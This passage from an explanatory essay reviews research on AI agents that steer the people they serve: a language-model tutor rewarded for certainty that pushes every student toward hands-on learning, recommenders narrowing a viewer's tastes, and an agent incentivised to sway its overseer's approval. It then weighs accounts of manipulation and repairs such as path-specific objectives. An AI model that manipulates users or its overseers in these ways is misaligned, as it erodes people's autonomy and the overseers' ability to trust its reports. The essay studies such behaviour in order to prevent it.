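where d is the distance between the partner's estimated strategies in two consecutive interactions. In most of the tests d was 1 if the strategy changed and 0 if it didn't, and β was 0.5.

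This formula rewards constancy rather than predictability. Suppose Maya strictly alternates between comedies and thrillers, and the program treats each genre as a strategy. A good model would predict every choice, but d would be 1 every time. If she chose at random, d would average 0.5. SMiRL's reward depends on how common each choice has been, so it would score alternating and random choices about equally. An auditor therefore has to check which kind of regularity a reward favours.

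In the circle task, the agent tries to get close to a partner it can't see, who waits at one of three points on a circle. If the agent finishes an interaction inside the circle, the partner moves to the next point. If the agent finishes outside, the partner doesn't move. The SILI agent learned to finish outside and then go to the same point every time.

In the driving task, a fast car has to pass a slow one before a hazard blocks the middle of three lanes. If the fast car passes early on the left, the slow driver learns the convention and moves right next time. Otherwise the slow driver moves into the lane the fast car last used, trying to cut it off. Wang and colleagues report that SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

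The most useful comparison is with an agent that knew its partner's true strategy. This agent matched SILI's task reward without needing to stabilise the partner, both in the three-point circle task and in a task where a robot arm reaches for one of three targets. The uninformed agent gained from a steady partner only because it couldn't tell what the partner would do. For Maya's recommender, that suggests asking her what she feels like watching before rewarding the program for keeping her habits steady.

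Information didn't replace stability in every task. When the partner could stand anywhere on the circle, the informed agent also learned to stabilise it, with occasional lapses that reduced its reward only slightly. In a game where a speaker names a goal and the agent has to find it, SILI beat the informed agent. Knowing the speaker's current code wasn't enough, because the agent still had to learn what the messages meant while the code kept changing.

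In the three-point task, the agent learned to stabilise the partner once the weight β reached 0.4, and task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the agent kept the partner still but neglected the task.

An agent can also learn to influence its partner without any stability reward. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, trained an earlier method, LILI, on task reward alone. In air hockey between two robot arms, the opponent aimed away from wherever the agent had last blocked, and the agent learned to draw shots towards the places it could block best. LILI stabilised partners less reliably, though. In the speaker game, it began to stabilise the speaker after about 1,250 interactions, then stopped because its task reward had fallen. SILI had learned to stabilise the speaker by about 250 interactions.

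All the partners in Wang and colleagues' tests followed fixed scripts and had no interests of their own. In most tasks, every strategy a partner might settle on was equally good for the agent. The results show that a stability reward can produce deliberate influence, but not how a person would respond to that influence or what they would lose.

### Energy prices for simulated office workers

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) added SMiRL's reward for familiar states to a program that sets hourly energy prices in an office. Each day the program receives the utility's prices and offers its own to the workers, who shift their energy use towards cheaper hours. The program's main goal is to reduce the building's energy bill. The added reward, weighted by α, is higher when the day's energy use resembles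 that of earlier days.

The paper gives two reasons for wanting regularity. People's energy use is fairly predictable in aggregate, so a program that favours familiar patterns might learn faster. Workers might also find it easier to adjust their habits to a stable system than to make sense of an unstable one. The second reason is fair, because prices that changed unpredictably every morning would be a nuisance.

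With α = 0.12, the program converged after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the added reward, and both versions ended with the same energy reward. Energy use was also more regular throughout with the added reward. A weight of 0.01 brought no clear benefit. With weights of 0.25 and above, the program did worse than with no added reward and settled on poorer prices. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much weight on familiarity discourages the program from trying new prices.

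Each step is one day, so 50,000 steps represent about 137 years of office life and 110,000 represent about 301. The researchers therefore trained the program on simulated workers before a planned experiment with real ones. This also makes the speed of learning depend on how closely the simulated workers resemble real people.

In the final pattern, the workers used no energy during the expensive hours but packed much of their use into the time just before. If many buildings did the same, the grid would face a new peak. Arnold and colleagues blame the energy reward, which doesn't penalize such peaks, rather than SMiRL. That is reasonable, but a reward for familiarity wouldn't correct the fault either, because harmful patterns can be regular too.

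### Whether the people changed or only their options

The three studies differ in what the researchers wanted from the reward and in what the agent could change.

| Study | Purpose of the reward | What became more regular | What the agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Caution about model errors | Recommendations | The videos on offer |
| Wang and colleagues | A stable partner, to make learning easier | The partner's strategy | The partner's strategy |
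| Arnold and colleagues | Stable energy use and faster learning | Daily energy use | Prices, and behaviour in response to them |

The office workers are the hardest case to classify. Their behaviour changed, so the program steered them in the broad sense. But they shifted their use because prices changed, and restoring the old prices should bring back the old behaviour. Some of the added regularity may simply reflect steadier prices. The partner in the circle task, by contrast, stays at its new point until the agent does something to move it.

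### A teacher that became certain about its students

A more recent experiment comes closer to the worry about Maya. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A second model played the students, and a third read each conversation and estimated the probability that the student belonged to each type. The teacher earned extra reward based on that estimate.

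The researchers compared rewards for certainty with rewards for accuracy. With two types of student, they can take the form

certainty = log 2 − H(p), accuracy = p(true type) − ½.

Suppose a student prefers stories, but after the conversation the third model assigns a 95% probability to her preferring hands-on activities. Certainty is then 0.49, the same as if the model had assigned 95% to stories. Accuracy is −0.45, compared with 0.45 for the right answer.

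A separate language model compared the trained teachers with a teacher that received no extra reward. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained teacher won. Information gain rewards the teacher for changing the third model's estimate, whether or not the change is towards the truth.

| Extra reward | Adapts to story students | Adapts to hands-on students | Adapts, both types | Overall quality |
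|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty (entropy) | 0.5 | 96 | 48.25 | 64.75 |
| Information gain | 66.5 | 81.5 | 74 | 33 |
| Improvement in accuracy | 94 | 56.5 | 75.25 | 40.25 |
| Improvement in log accuracy | 94.5 | 53.5 | 74 | 57.5 |

The teacher rewarded for certainty pushed hands-on learning on every student. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the teacher trying to convince the third model that the student was one particular type. In one conversation, a student asks for stories and games. The teacher replies as though the student had asked for hands-on learning, and the student soon agrees: "I learn best when I can actually do things."

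This teacher had stopped serving one type of student, which can be seen only in the separate results for each type. Averaged across types, it won almost half of the comparisons on adapting to students, and the judge preferred its conversations on overall quality.

The certainty reward wasn't the only cause, since the main reward in this task took no account of individual preferences, and Wan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the teacher without any extra reward. A reward for information gain doesn't depend on the truth either, yet the teacher given that reward did better with both types of student than the teacher without an extra reward. The sample conversation is also weak evidence about real students, because a language model playing a student may agree far too easily.

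The accuracy rewards worked because the researchers had assigned each student a type and could check the teacher's estimate against it. Real students have no assigned type. If the designer instead asked them for their preferences after the lesson, a teacher that had changed those preferences to match its estimate would score as accurate. The teacher also dragged out conversations when it was rewarded for accuracy at every turn, but not when it was rewarded only for improvements.

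### Learning by bringing out differences

An agent can also become more certain about a person by putting them in situations where different people would act differently. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that does this. It scores a state by how much the likely next actions differ between the goals a person might have:

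M(s) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals i and j.

Here π̄ᵢ gives the probabilities of a person's next action if their goal is i, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so M is low then. Once the batter is ready, one reaches for a frying pan and the other for a muffin tin, so M is high. The robot chooses actions that make such moments come sooner while still helping with the cooking.

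The robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and a game of hide-and-seek. It influences people, but it benefits from the differences between them. If everyone had the same habits, M would be zero everywhere and the robot would have nothing to look for.

The method assumes that the person's goal is on a known list and stays the same, so it wouldn't detect if the robot's actions changed the goal. Learning about someone also isn't always in their interest. In hide-and-seek, the robot tries to learn the hider's strategy so that it can catch them.

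### Experiments with human participants

Some evidence suggests that real people can become more predictable to a model without changing their goals. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied training that infers a reward function from people's choices between two options. The algorithm has to assume a rule for how people choose, and the researchers tried to get people to follow that rule more closely.

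Participants learned how a task awarded points, then compared two paths for a delivery vehicle. They could prefer the path that had collected more points so far or the one with fewer departures from the best possible decisions. When the screen showed the number used by one of these rules beside each path, participants' choices fitted that rule significantly better, although nobody told them to use it. Each group in this test had about 40 people. Training people to follow a rule had a similar effect in groups of ten, and changing the wording of the question sometimes did too.

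A better fit didn't always help the algorithm learn. People trained to count points followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. In this study, the designers influenced people's choices without changing the underlying point system. A learning agent that controlled the display or the questions could make people fit its model in the same way.

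People can also resist influence in ways that scripted partners don't. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a driving study with 20 participants and 60 interactions. As participants gained experience with two comparison robots, they found ways to avoid or reduce the robots' influence. With the paper's own method, they drove more defensively throughout and felt that they had to change their behaviour more. The paper suggests that a robot can keep influencing people who can't easily anticipate what it will do. Being hard to anticipate could therefore let an agent make the people around it more predictable.

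## Judging whether the influence is manipulation

People often welcome being made more predictable. Lane markings keep drivers in their lanes, drivers signal before they turn, and a volleyball player steps back so that a teammate knows to take the ball. Holtman used road signals as an example of acceptable pressure, and few people would call any of these manipulation. So an auditor who finds that an agent makes people more predictable still has to judge how it does so.

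The care robot that served lunch only at noon until the resident gave up on other times could instead ask her each morning when she wants to eat. Either way, it would soon predict her lunchtime well, but if it asks, its prediction is based on what she told it, and she can give a different answer the next day.

Lane markings have some of the same virtues. Drivers can see the lines and know they are there to prevent crashes, which drivers also want to avoid. The lines affect where a car sits on the road, but the driver still chooses the destination. However, a driver who ignores them may be fined. Acceptable influence doesn't always have to be easy to refuse, at least when it applies to everyone and protects the people it restricts.

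### Incentive and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) compares definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine the four into a new definition, because researchers disagree about how to measure each one and which of them a definition needs.

The paper uses the instrumental control incentive described earlier as its notion of incentive. One example in the paper is a recommender that gains engagement by making its users more predictable.

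An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, because the agent may never act on it. A designer also can't always find the incentive by reading the objective. Training a language model to imitate human text, for example, rewards it for imitating any manipulation in that text.

Some researchers class all intentional influence as manipulative, which avoids the need to judge harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program is meant to change what students believe, and a student can meaningfully consent to that.

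The paper counts a system as having intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One definition the paper reviews, by Hal Ashton, draws on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

These conditions are hard to check in a language model, whose world model, if it has one, is implicit in its weights, but easier to check in an agent that plans with an explicit world model. In the constructed example with λ = 1, the agent could have served Maya throughout, its model predicted that the nudge would make her habits typical, and nudging her gave it a score of 7.5 instead of 5. If it can also observe her habits through her clicks, it meets all four conditions.

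Another test is to change what the agent's actions do and see whether its behaviour adapts. In the constructed example, nudging Maya isn't worthwhile for the agent if it leaves her habits unchanged. An agent that knew this would stop nudging, so we can conclude that it was nudging to change her habits.

It is less clear whether a definition of manipulation should require intent. Without that requirement, an agent that tries a random action once and happens to mislead someone could count as a manipulator. But if intent is required, an auditor needs a way to measure it, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Laws also differ, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

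The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position in between. She holds that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. An agent with an uncertainty penalty fits this description quite well, because it pursues a low penalty and nothing in its objective accounts for the harm to Maya's tastes.

### Covertness and harm

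Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation probably requires that the person is at least partly unaware of the influence.

It is hard to specify what the person has to know. Maya knows that a program picks her videos, but she may not know how it was trained or that its objective includes an uncertainty penalty. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single answer fits every context.

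A workable standard is whether the viewer is right about the program's purpose. She probably assumes it picks videos she will like. If it instead picks videos that will make her easier to predict, she is wrong about something that matters, even if she could find the formula in a technical paper.

Surveys are an unreliable way to measure covertness. People can be mistaken about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. The designers of a complex system may not understand its strategy either.

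Under one definition in the paper, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, so judging harm requires a comparison. Comparing Maya with her earlier self isn't enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing her with how she would have changed without the recommender is more sensible, but "without" could mean random recommendations, a competitor's program or no platform at all. Her tastes might also have changed for the worse on their own.

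Influence can also benefit a person and still bypass their judgment. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people tend to leave defaults alone. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. Maya might be content with thrillers, so an auditor who counted only complaints or lost money would miss any harm to her autonomy.

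### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition explains why people feel tricked when they later learn of the influence.

In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions away from an ideal. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things the person has reason to want, and emotions fit the situation. Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of what is ideal, which is hard to apply to a program that has no view about what Maya should want. Anne Barnhill's variant is easier to apply because it uses what is actually in the person's interest.

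Noggle's account covers open pressure, such as deliberately making someone feel undue guilt. It works less well for trickery that improves a person's choices. If a program covertly steered Maya away from gambling videos, her desires might move closer to the ideal, yet she could reasonably feel manipulated when she found out.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example borrowed from Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The guilt trip is obvious, but she cancels anyway. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation had to be hidden, the same conduct would stop being manipulation if the victim happened to discover it. Policymakers might then conclude that they should teach the public to spot manipulation and leave the manipulators alone.

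Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that once Janice knows what her father is doing, she can weigh it like any other fact. If she gives in, they say, either his pressure was irresistible, which makes it coercion, or she acted on a bad reason of her own. Their reply is consistent, but it fits poorly with how most people would describe the father.

Klenk instead argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. This covers a lot of ordinary selling, as well as parents distracting a toddler. Klenk accepts that result because, on this account, manipulation isn't necessarily wrong.

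Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most AI systems at the time couldn't represent causes. A language model can now write a plausible reason beside each recommendation, but the influence can still be manipulation under Klenk's definition, which depends on whether the agent would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. An agent that maximises clicks minus an uncertainty penalty would have chosen it anyway, since neither term measures whether Maya understands anything.

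The three accounts differ on whether an agent that openly narrows someone's habits is manipulating them. Suppose Maya sees a notice that the program is showing her more thrillers because it predicts her better when she watches them. If she understands this, the influence isn't hidden, so it isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. On Klenk's account, it is still manipulation if the program chose the thrillers without regard to her reasons and the operator added the notice afterwards. On Noggle's account, or Barnhill's variant, the answer depends on whether she has good reason to want what she now wants.

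They largely agree that narrowing isn't manipulation when it is only a by-product, as when months of cautious recommendations made Maya lose interest in opera. Carroll and colleagues quote Susser's group as requiring intentional influence, Klenk requires an aim, and Noggle's manipulator is trying to move someone away from an ideal. But Maya's tastes end up just as narrow either way, so finding that an agent doesn't manipulate is a poor reason to stop an audit. And if the operator learns of the narrowing and keeps the program because its accuracy has improved, the narrowing is no longer accidental on the operator's part.

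### A study that made people fit a model

The delivery-vehicle study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is a useful test because the researchers tried to make people easier to model and reported their methods in detail. Each move usually lost a point, a coin earned one, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The algorithm had to infer these values from people's choices between two paths.

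The *points rule* favours the path with the higher score so far, and the *decision rule* favours the path with fewer departures from the best possible moves. These two rules can conflict, for example when one path picks up a coin but heads away from the destination.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a rule:

- The display groups saw each path's score, or the number behind the decision rule, beside the path.
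- The training groups learned to calculate one of these numbers, then practised choosing by it and received corrections. In a follow-up, new groups had the same training and then made their choices in a different game, about a spaceship.
- The wording groups got a new question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

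The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the rule.

| Method | Rule | People (influenced / control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Points | 39 / 42 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Display | Decision | 43 / 42 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Decision | 10 / 10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then new game | Points | 10 / 10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
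| Training, then new game | Decision | 10 / 10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Wording | Points | 9 / 9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Wording | Decision | 9 / 9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

All the increases in the table are statistically significant, but the two small decreases are not. The display results are the most convincing because the groups were larger and all answered the same question. The training groups also got a differently worded question. People who had learned the points rule had to say which path had the highest score so far, so some of the effect may just be people answering the question correctly.

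The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the main training experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the decision rule, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

Another experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels with random exits and tested a third rule, which depends on how much a path changes the expected final score. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move people towards this rule, but its only significant effect was to move them towards the decision rule.

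### Disclosure, consent and a narrow task

Training was the most open of the three methods, because the instructions stated the rule. The display was less open, since participants could see the numbers without realising that the researchers expected the numbers to change their choices. But it gave them a relevant fact about each path, which counts in its favour on Klenk's account. The new wording was the hardest to notice, because nobody in those groups saw the other questions.

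Because of an error, participants in the display experiment never saw the consent form. The researchers reported this to their ethics board, which allowed them to use the data.

People can also agree to take part in a study without agreeing with the rule it teaches. After the main training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with their rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People followed each rule about 75% of the time, but the average rating was 6.3 for the decision rule and 4.2 for the points rule. An agent that measured only how well people fitted its model would have missed this difference.

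The narrowness of the task was probably the main reason the influence was acceptable. The researchers had invented the points, so participants had little personal stake in where the vehicle went. The aim was to change how people turned a known set of values into choices, without changing the values themselves.

Even so, people trained on the points rule, which was easier to follow, also used it in the spaceship game. Training on the decision rule had no effect there, although participants agreed with that rule more (6.6 against 4.8). The researchers suspect that the decision rule was too tiring to apply after learning two games. Participants made their choices in the new game straight after training, so we can't tell from these results how long the effect lasts.

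Suppose Maya's recommender could choose its own questions and earned reward for predicting her answers. It might find that "Which would you start tonight?" gets more predictable answers than "Which do you prefer?", and stop asking the second question. Her tastes would be unchanged, but if the program still recorded her answers as her preferences, it could predict her answers accurately and still be wrong about what she prefers.

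Unlike the researchers, the recommender would have no ethics board and no known set of values to check its conclusions against. It would also keep any wording that reduced its error, whatever its other effects. Those effects are hard to foresee, as the researchers' own questions show. In the wording experiment, the researchers shortlisted candidate questions and chose by vote, and in the tunnel experiment, a carefully chosen question still moved people towards the wrong rule.

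A designer could also improve the fit without influencing anyone, by having the algorithm assume the decision rule. In all four control groups in the table, the decision rule matched people's choices better than the points rule did. In the wording experiment, it matched 69.9% of choices with no influence, while the points rule matched only 65.2% even after the researchers had changed the question. The points rule is simpler to learn with, but that is a weak reason to change how people answer.

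### Questions for a designer

A designer should ask the following questions in order. The first two help separate persuasion, manipulation and coercion. The third identifies open influence that a person would still reject, and the last two help the designer decide what to do about the influence.

1. *Did the person know?* She should know that the agent is influencing her and roughly why. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if most users would be surprised to learn the purpose.

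2. *Could she refuse?* Refusing should be easy and shouldn't cost her the service. The test for Maya is whether she can turn off the narrowing and keep the recommendations. The care-home resident can't realistically refuse a robot that serves lunch only at noon. If refusal is impossible, as with lane markings, the designer needs a justification that the people affected would accept.

3. *Would she endorse the change?* Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want in advance, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The designer should do both, because someone whose tastes have changed may approve of the change only because of it. Platforms also have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

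4. *Does it last beyond the task?* A driver who keeps to a lane on the motorway doesn't walk in straight lines at home. If Maya picks only thrillers on the platform but still chooses widely at a friend's house, the program has affected a habit in one place. If she has lost interest in everything else, the effect is much more serious. The spaceship game shows that a designer has to measure this, even when the task looks self-contained.

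5. *Does the agent gain only because its model is limited?* The designer should imagine giving the agent a perfect model of the person. If the gain from influencing her disappears, the agent is changing her to make up for its own ignorance, and the designer should collect better data or let the agent ask her. In the three-point circle task, for instance, an agent that knew its partner's strategy did just as well without stabilising the partner. If the gain remains, the designer has to look at who benefits. Two drivers who could predict each other perfectly would still need a convention about who goes first, and it would help them both. A penalty on Maya's natural variety would also survive a perfect model, but it would benefit only the agent's score.

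## Removing the incentive while keeping the caution

Setting λ to zero would stop the nudge in the constructed example, but it would also bring back the overrated videos the penalty was meant to exclude. A good repair keeps the agent cautious about videos it knows little about but removes its incentive to change Maya. DORL's entropy term offsets that incentive with a bonus for variety, and Bayesian planning avoids it by dropping the penalty. Other repairs keep some form of caution and change how Maya's own development counts towards the objective.

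### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into two parts. The *delicate* part is whatever is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's tastes or political beliefs. The paper calls the rest *robust*. Nobody could easily write down which tastes Maya ought to have, so the method removes the agent's incentive to influence them instead of trying to reward the right ones.

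Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state as it develops over time. An ordinary agent maximises the return it expects when Z responds to a. The path-specific objective is instead

U(a, Z_ā),

the return when the agent takes a but Z develops as it would have under ā. To calculate this for Maya, the designer runs the world model once with the default recommendations and records how her tastes develop. The designer then runs it again with the recommendations under test, overwriting her tastes at every step with the recorded ones. The clicks and penalties from this second run make up the score.

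Overwriting her tastes in the causal diagram removes every arrow into them from the agent's decision, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them by Everitt and colleagues' criterion. The agent stays cautious because the uncertainty of each video still affects the penalty directly.

In the constructed example with λ = 1, serving Maya is the default and still returns 5. Nudging her returns 4.8, the value calculated earlier for a nudge that leaves her habits unchanged, so the agent serves her. If typical habits gave a reward of 1.2 per step instead of 0.9, the ordinary objective would favour nudging, which would score 10.2 against 5 for serving. The path-specific scores would stay at 4.8 for nudging and 5 for serving, because their calculation doesn't include typical habits.

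Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its return as if the person would stay there whatever it did. Under that calculation the short way earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

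The agent still responds to what actually happens. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the water by mistake and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, but the objective would also give the agent no reason to help the person out. If Maya's tastes narrowed for some other reason, a path-specific recommender would likewise serve her thrillers and gain nothing by widening her tastes again.

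### Choosing a default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. Without a good simulator, the designer can use a simple rule, for example that a viewer likes her favourite genre slightly more each month. The crudest option is to assume that her tastes stay as they are now. Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a version of this, in which the designer learns a model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and uses it to reward the agent. Only the model used for scoring is frozen, so Maya's own tastes can still change.

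The estimate must not depend on the action under test, even indirectly. If the designer took Maya's tastes from the same simulated run as her clicks, the result would be the ordinary objective again. The existing recommender is also a risky default, because if it narrows viewers' tastes, the designer will score the new agent on how well it serves a Maya whose tastes have already narrowed.

### What happened to simulated readers

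Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. Without a repair, the recommenders gradually attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that determines which recommenders survive.

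Users' interests drifted less with each of the three defaults than with the ordinary score, and simulating a policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Users' interests still drifted. They drifted even when a program chose articles at random, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it shows users the same topics more often.

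### Where path-specific objectives fall short

The method therefore depends on the assumption that any influence the agent exerts without an incentive to do so will be mild, which Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But the articles someone finds most interesting might also radicalise them, in which case an agent would cause harm just by choosing interesting articles. A single case can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem.

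Also, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect beyond a single step, because Maya would have to watch ten thrillers while her tastes developed as though she hadn't. A simulator can produce this combination, but only with assumptions about people that experiments can't check. The logs may also contain very few viewers who watched a long run of thrillers and kept broad tastes, so the repair may depend on the model's predictions where they are least reliable.

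The designer also has to decide which parts of Maya are delicate, and then observe them at least partly. Anything left out stays open to influence. If Z covers her favourite genres but not her patience, the agent can still gain by making her quicker to accept the first suggestion. Marking too much as delicate also causes problems, because a tutoring program that treated its student's knowledge as delicate would have no incentive to teach.

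A cruder way to cut the path is to shorten the agent's horizon. *MONA* (2025) describes an agent that learns from its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each action, with no credit for later rewards. The paper proves that this agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards that its action immediately produces, but not on later ones. In the constructed example, the agent would serve, because serving scores 0.5 and nudging scores 0.3. If it looked two steps ahead at λ = 1, it would nudge instead, because nudging would score 1.1 and serving 1.0. However, the agent plans only as well as the overseer can judge long-term consequences, and it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

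### Charging for departures from a natural course

A path-specific agent is indifferent to what happens to Maya's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* takes a different approach and charges the agent for unwanted shifts, whether or not it had an incentive to cause them. The researchers first train a model on logged choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score each item x that a user chooses by three sets of preferences:

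score = uₜ·x + ν₁(u₀·x) + ν₂(uₜʳ·x).

Here uₜ is the user's current preferences, u₀ is her preferences at the start, and uₜʳ is what she would prefer by now if a program had picked her options at random. Each product measures how well the item suits one of these sets of preferences, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much u₀ and uₜʳ count. Suppose a thriller scores 1 on Maya's current preferences but −0.5 on each of the other two sets. With both weights at 1, its total is zero. A comedy that scores 0.6 on all three has a total of 1.8.

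The random recommender stands in for the natural development of a user's preferences. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who knew the whole catalogue and had full control over how her preferences changed, but nobody can collect data on such a person. Showing random options removes the influence of the recommender's choices but not that of the catalogue, so on a platform stocked mostly with thrillers, the baseline would still lean towards thrillers.

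The researchers tested this on simulated users who choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, which makes those preferences more profitable for a recommender. Long-horizon recommenders plan ahead, while myopic ones consider only the next choice.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
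| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender with a penalty had the highest total. The myopic recommender's total was 40% lower, and the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's was 35% lower than the myopic one's. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders on the same total they used to judge them. The separate columns are more informative. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender's choices scored well by the preferences users had after it changed them, but slightly below zero by their original preferences. Adding the penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which would matter to a platform that sells advertising.

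The myopic recommender without a penalty pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. This is a reason not to rely on a short horizon alone.

In practice, a designer would have to train and evaluate the recommender with a learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but gave the unpenalised one a total of 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. For the penalised one, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. An audit with a learned model could therefore understate the harm of a recommender that shifts people's preferences far.

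Whether a simplified version of the penalty prevents nudging depends on its weight. In the constructed example, suppose the designer subtracts w from the agent's reward for every step at which Maya's habits differ from what they would have been. The return from nudging is then 7.5 − 9w, so w has to exceed 0.28 to prevent it. If typical habits gave a reward of 1.2 per step, w would have to exceed 0.58. A path-specific objective needs no such weight, but it also doesn't penalize side effects.

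### Penalties that freeze people as they are

A recommender that is penalized whenever Maya's tastes depart from those she had on her first day has an incentive to stop her from outgrowing them. The preference-shift paper warns against this incentive and uses a mixture of standards partly to avoid it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, studied the error in a more general setting. They reward an agent for keeping future tasks possible, so that it doesn't break a vase on its way across a room. But if someone nearby is eating lunch, tasks that involve the food will soon become impossible. The agent can keep those tasks possible by taking the food away.

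They call this an *interference incentive* and define a test for it. The designer removes the reward for the main task and checks whether any policy now scores higher than a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the incentive exists. An uncertainty penalty can also create this incentive. With the task rewards removed from the constructed example, serving Maya scores −5 and nudging her scores −1.4, so the penalty alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. Under the path-specific objective, both score −5.

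The remedy is to simulate the baseline alongside the agent and give the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that the baseline could also complete it. In a deterministic environment, if the agent is n steps from a goal and the baseline is n′ steps from it, the credit is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Once the person has eaten lunch in the baseline, the agent gets no credit for tasks that need the food, so it gains nothing by taking it.

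One test simulated a restaurant where a dish of sushi moved along a belt towards a customer. The agent removed the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a neural network approximated the reward, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. In other tasks, the baseline made no difference to how well the agent avoided side effects. The proof that the baseline prevents interference covers only environments without randomness, so it doesn't apply to Maya's.

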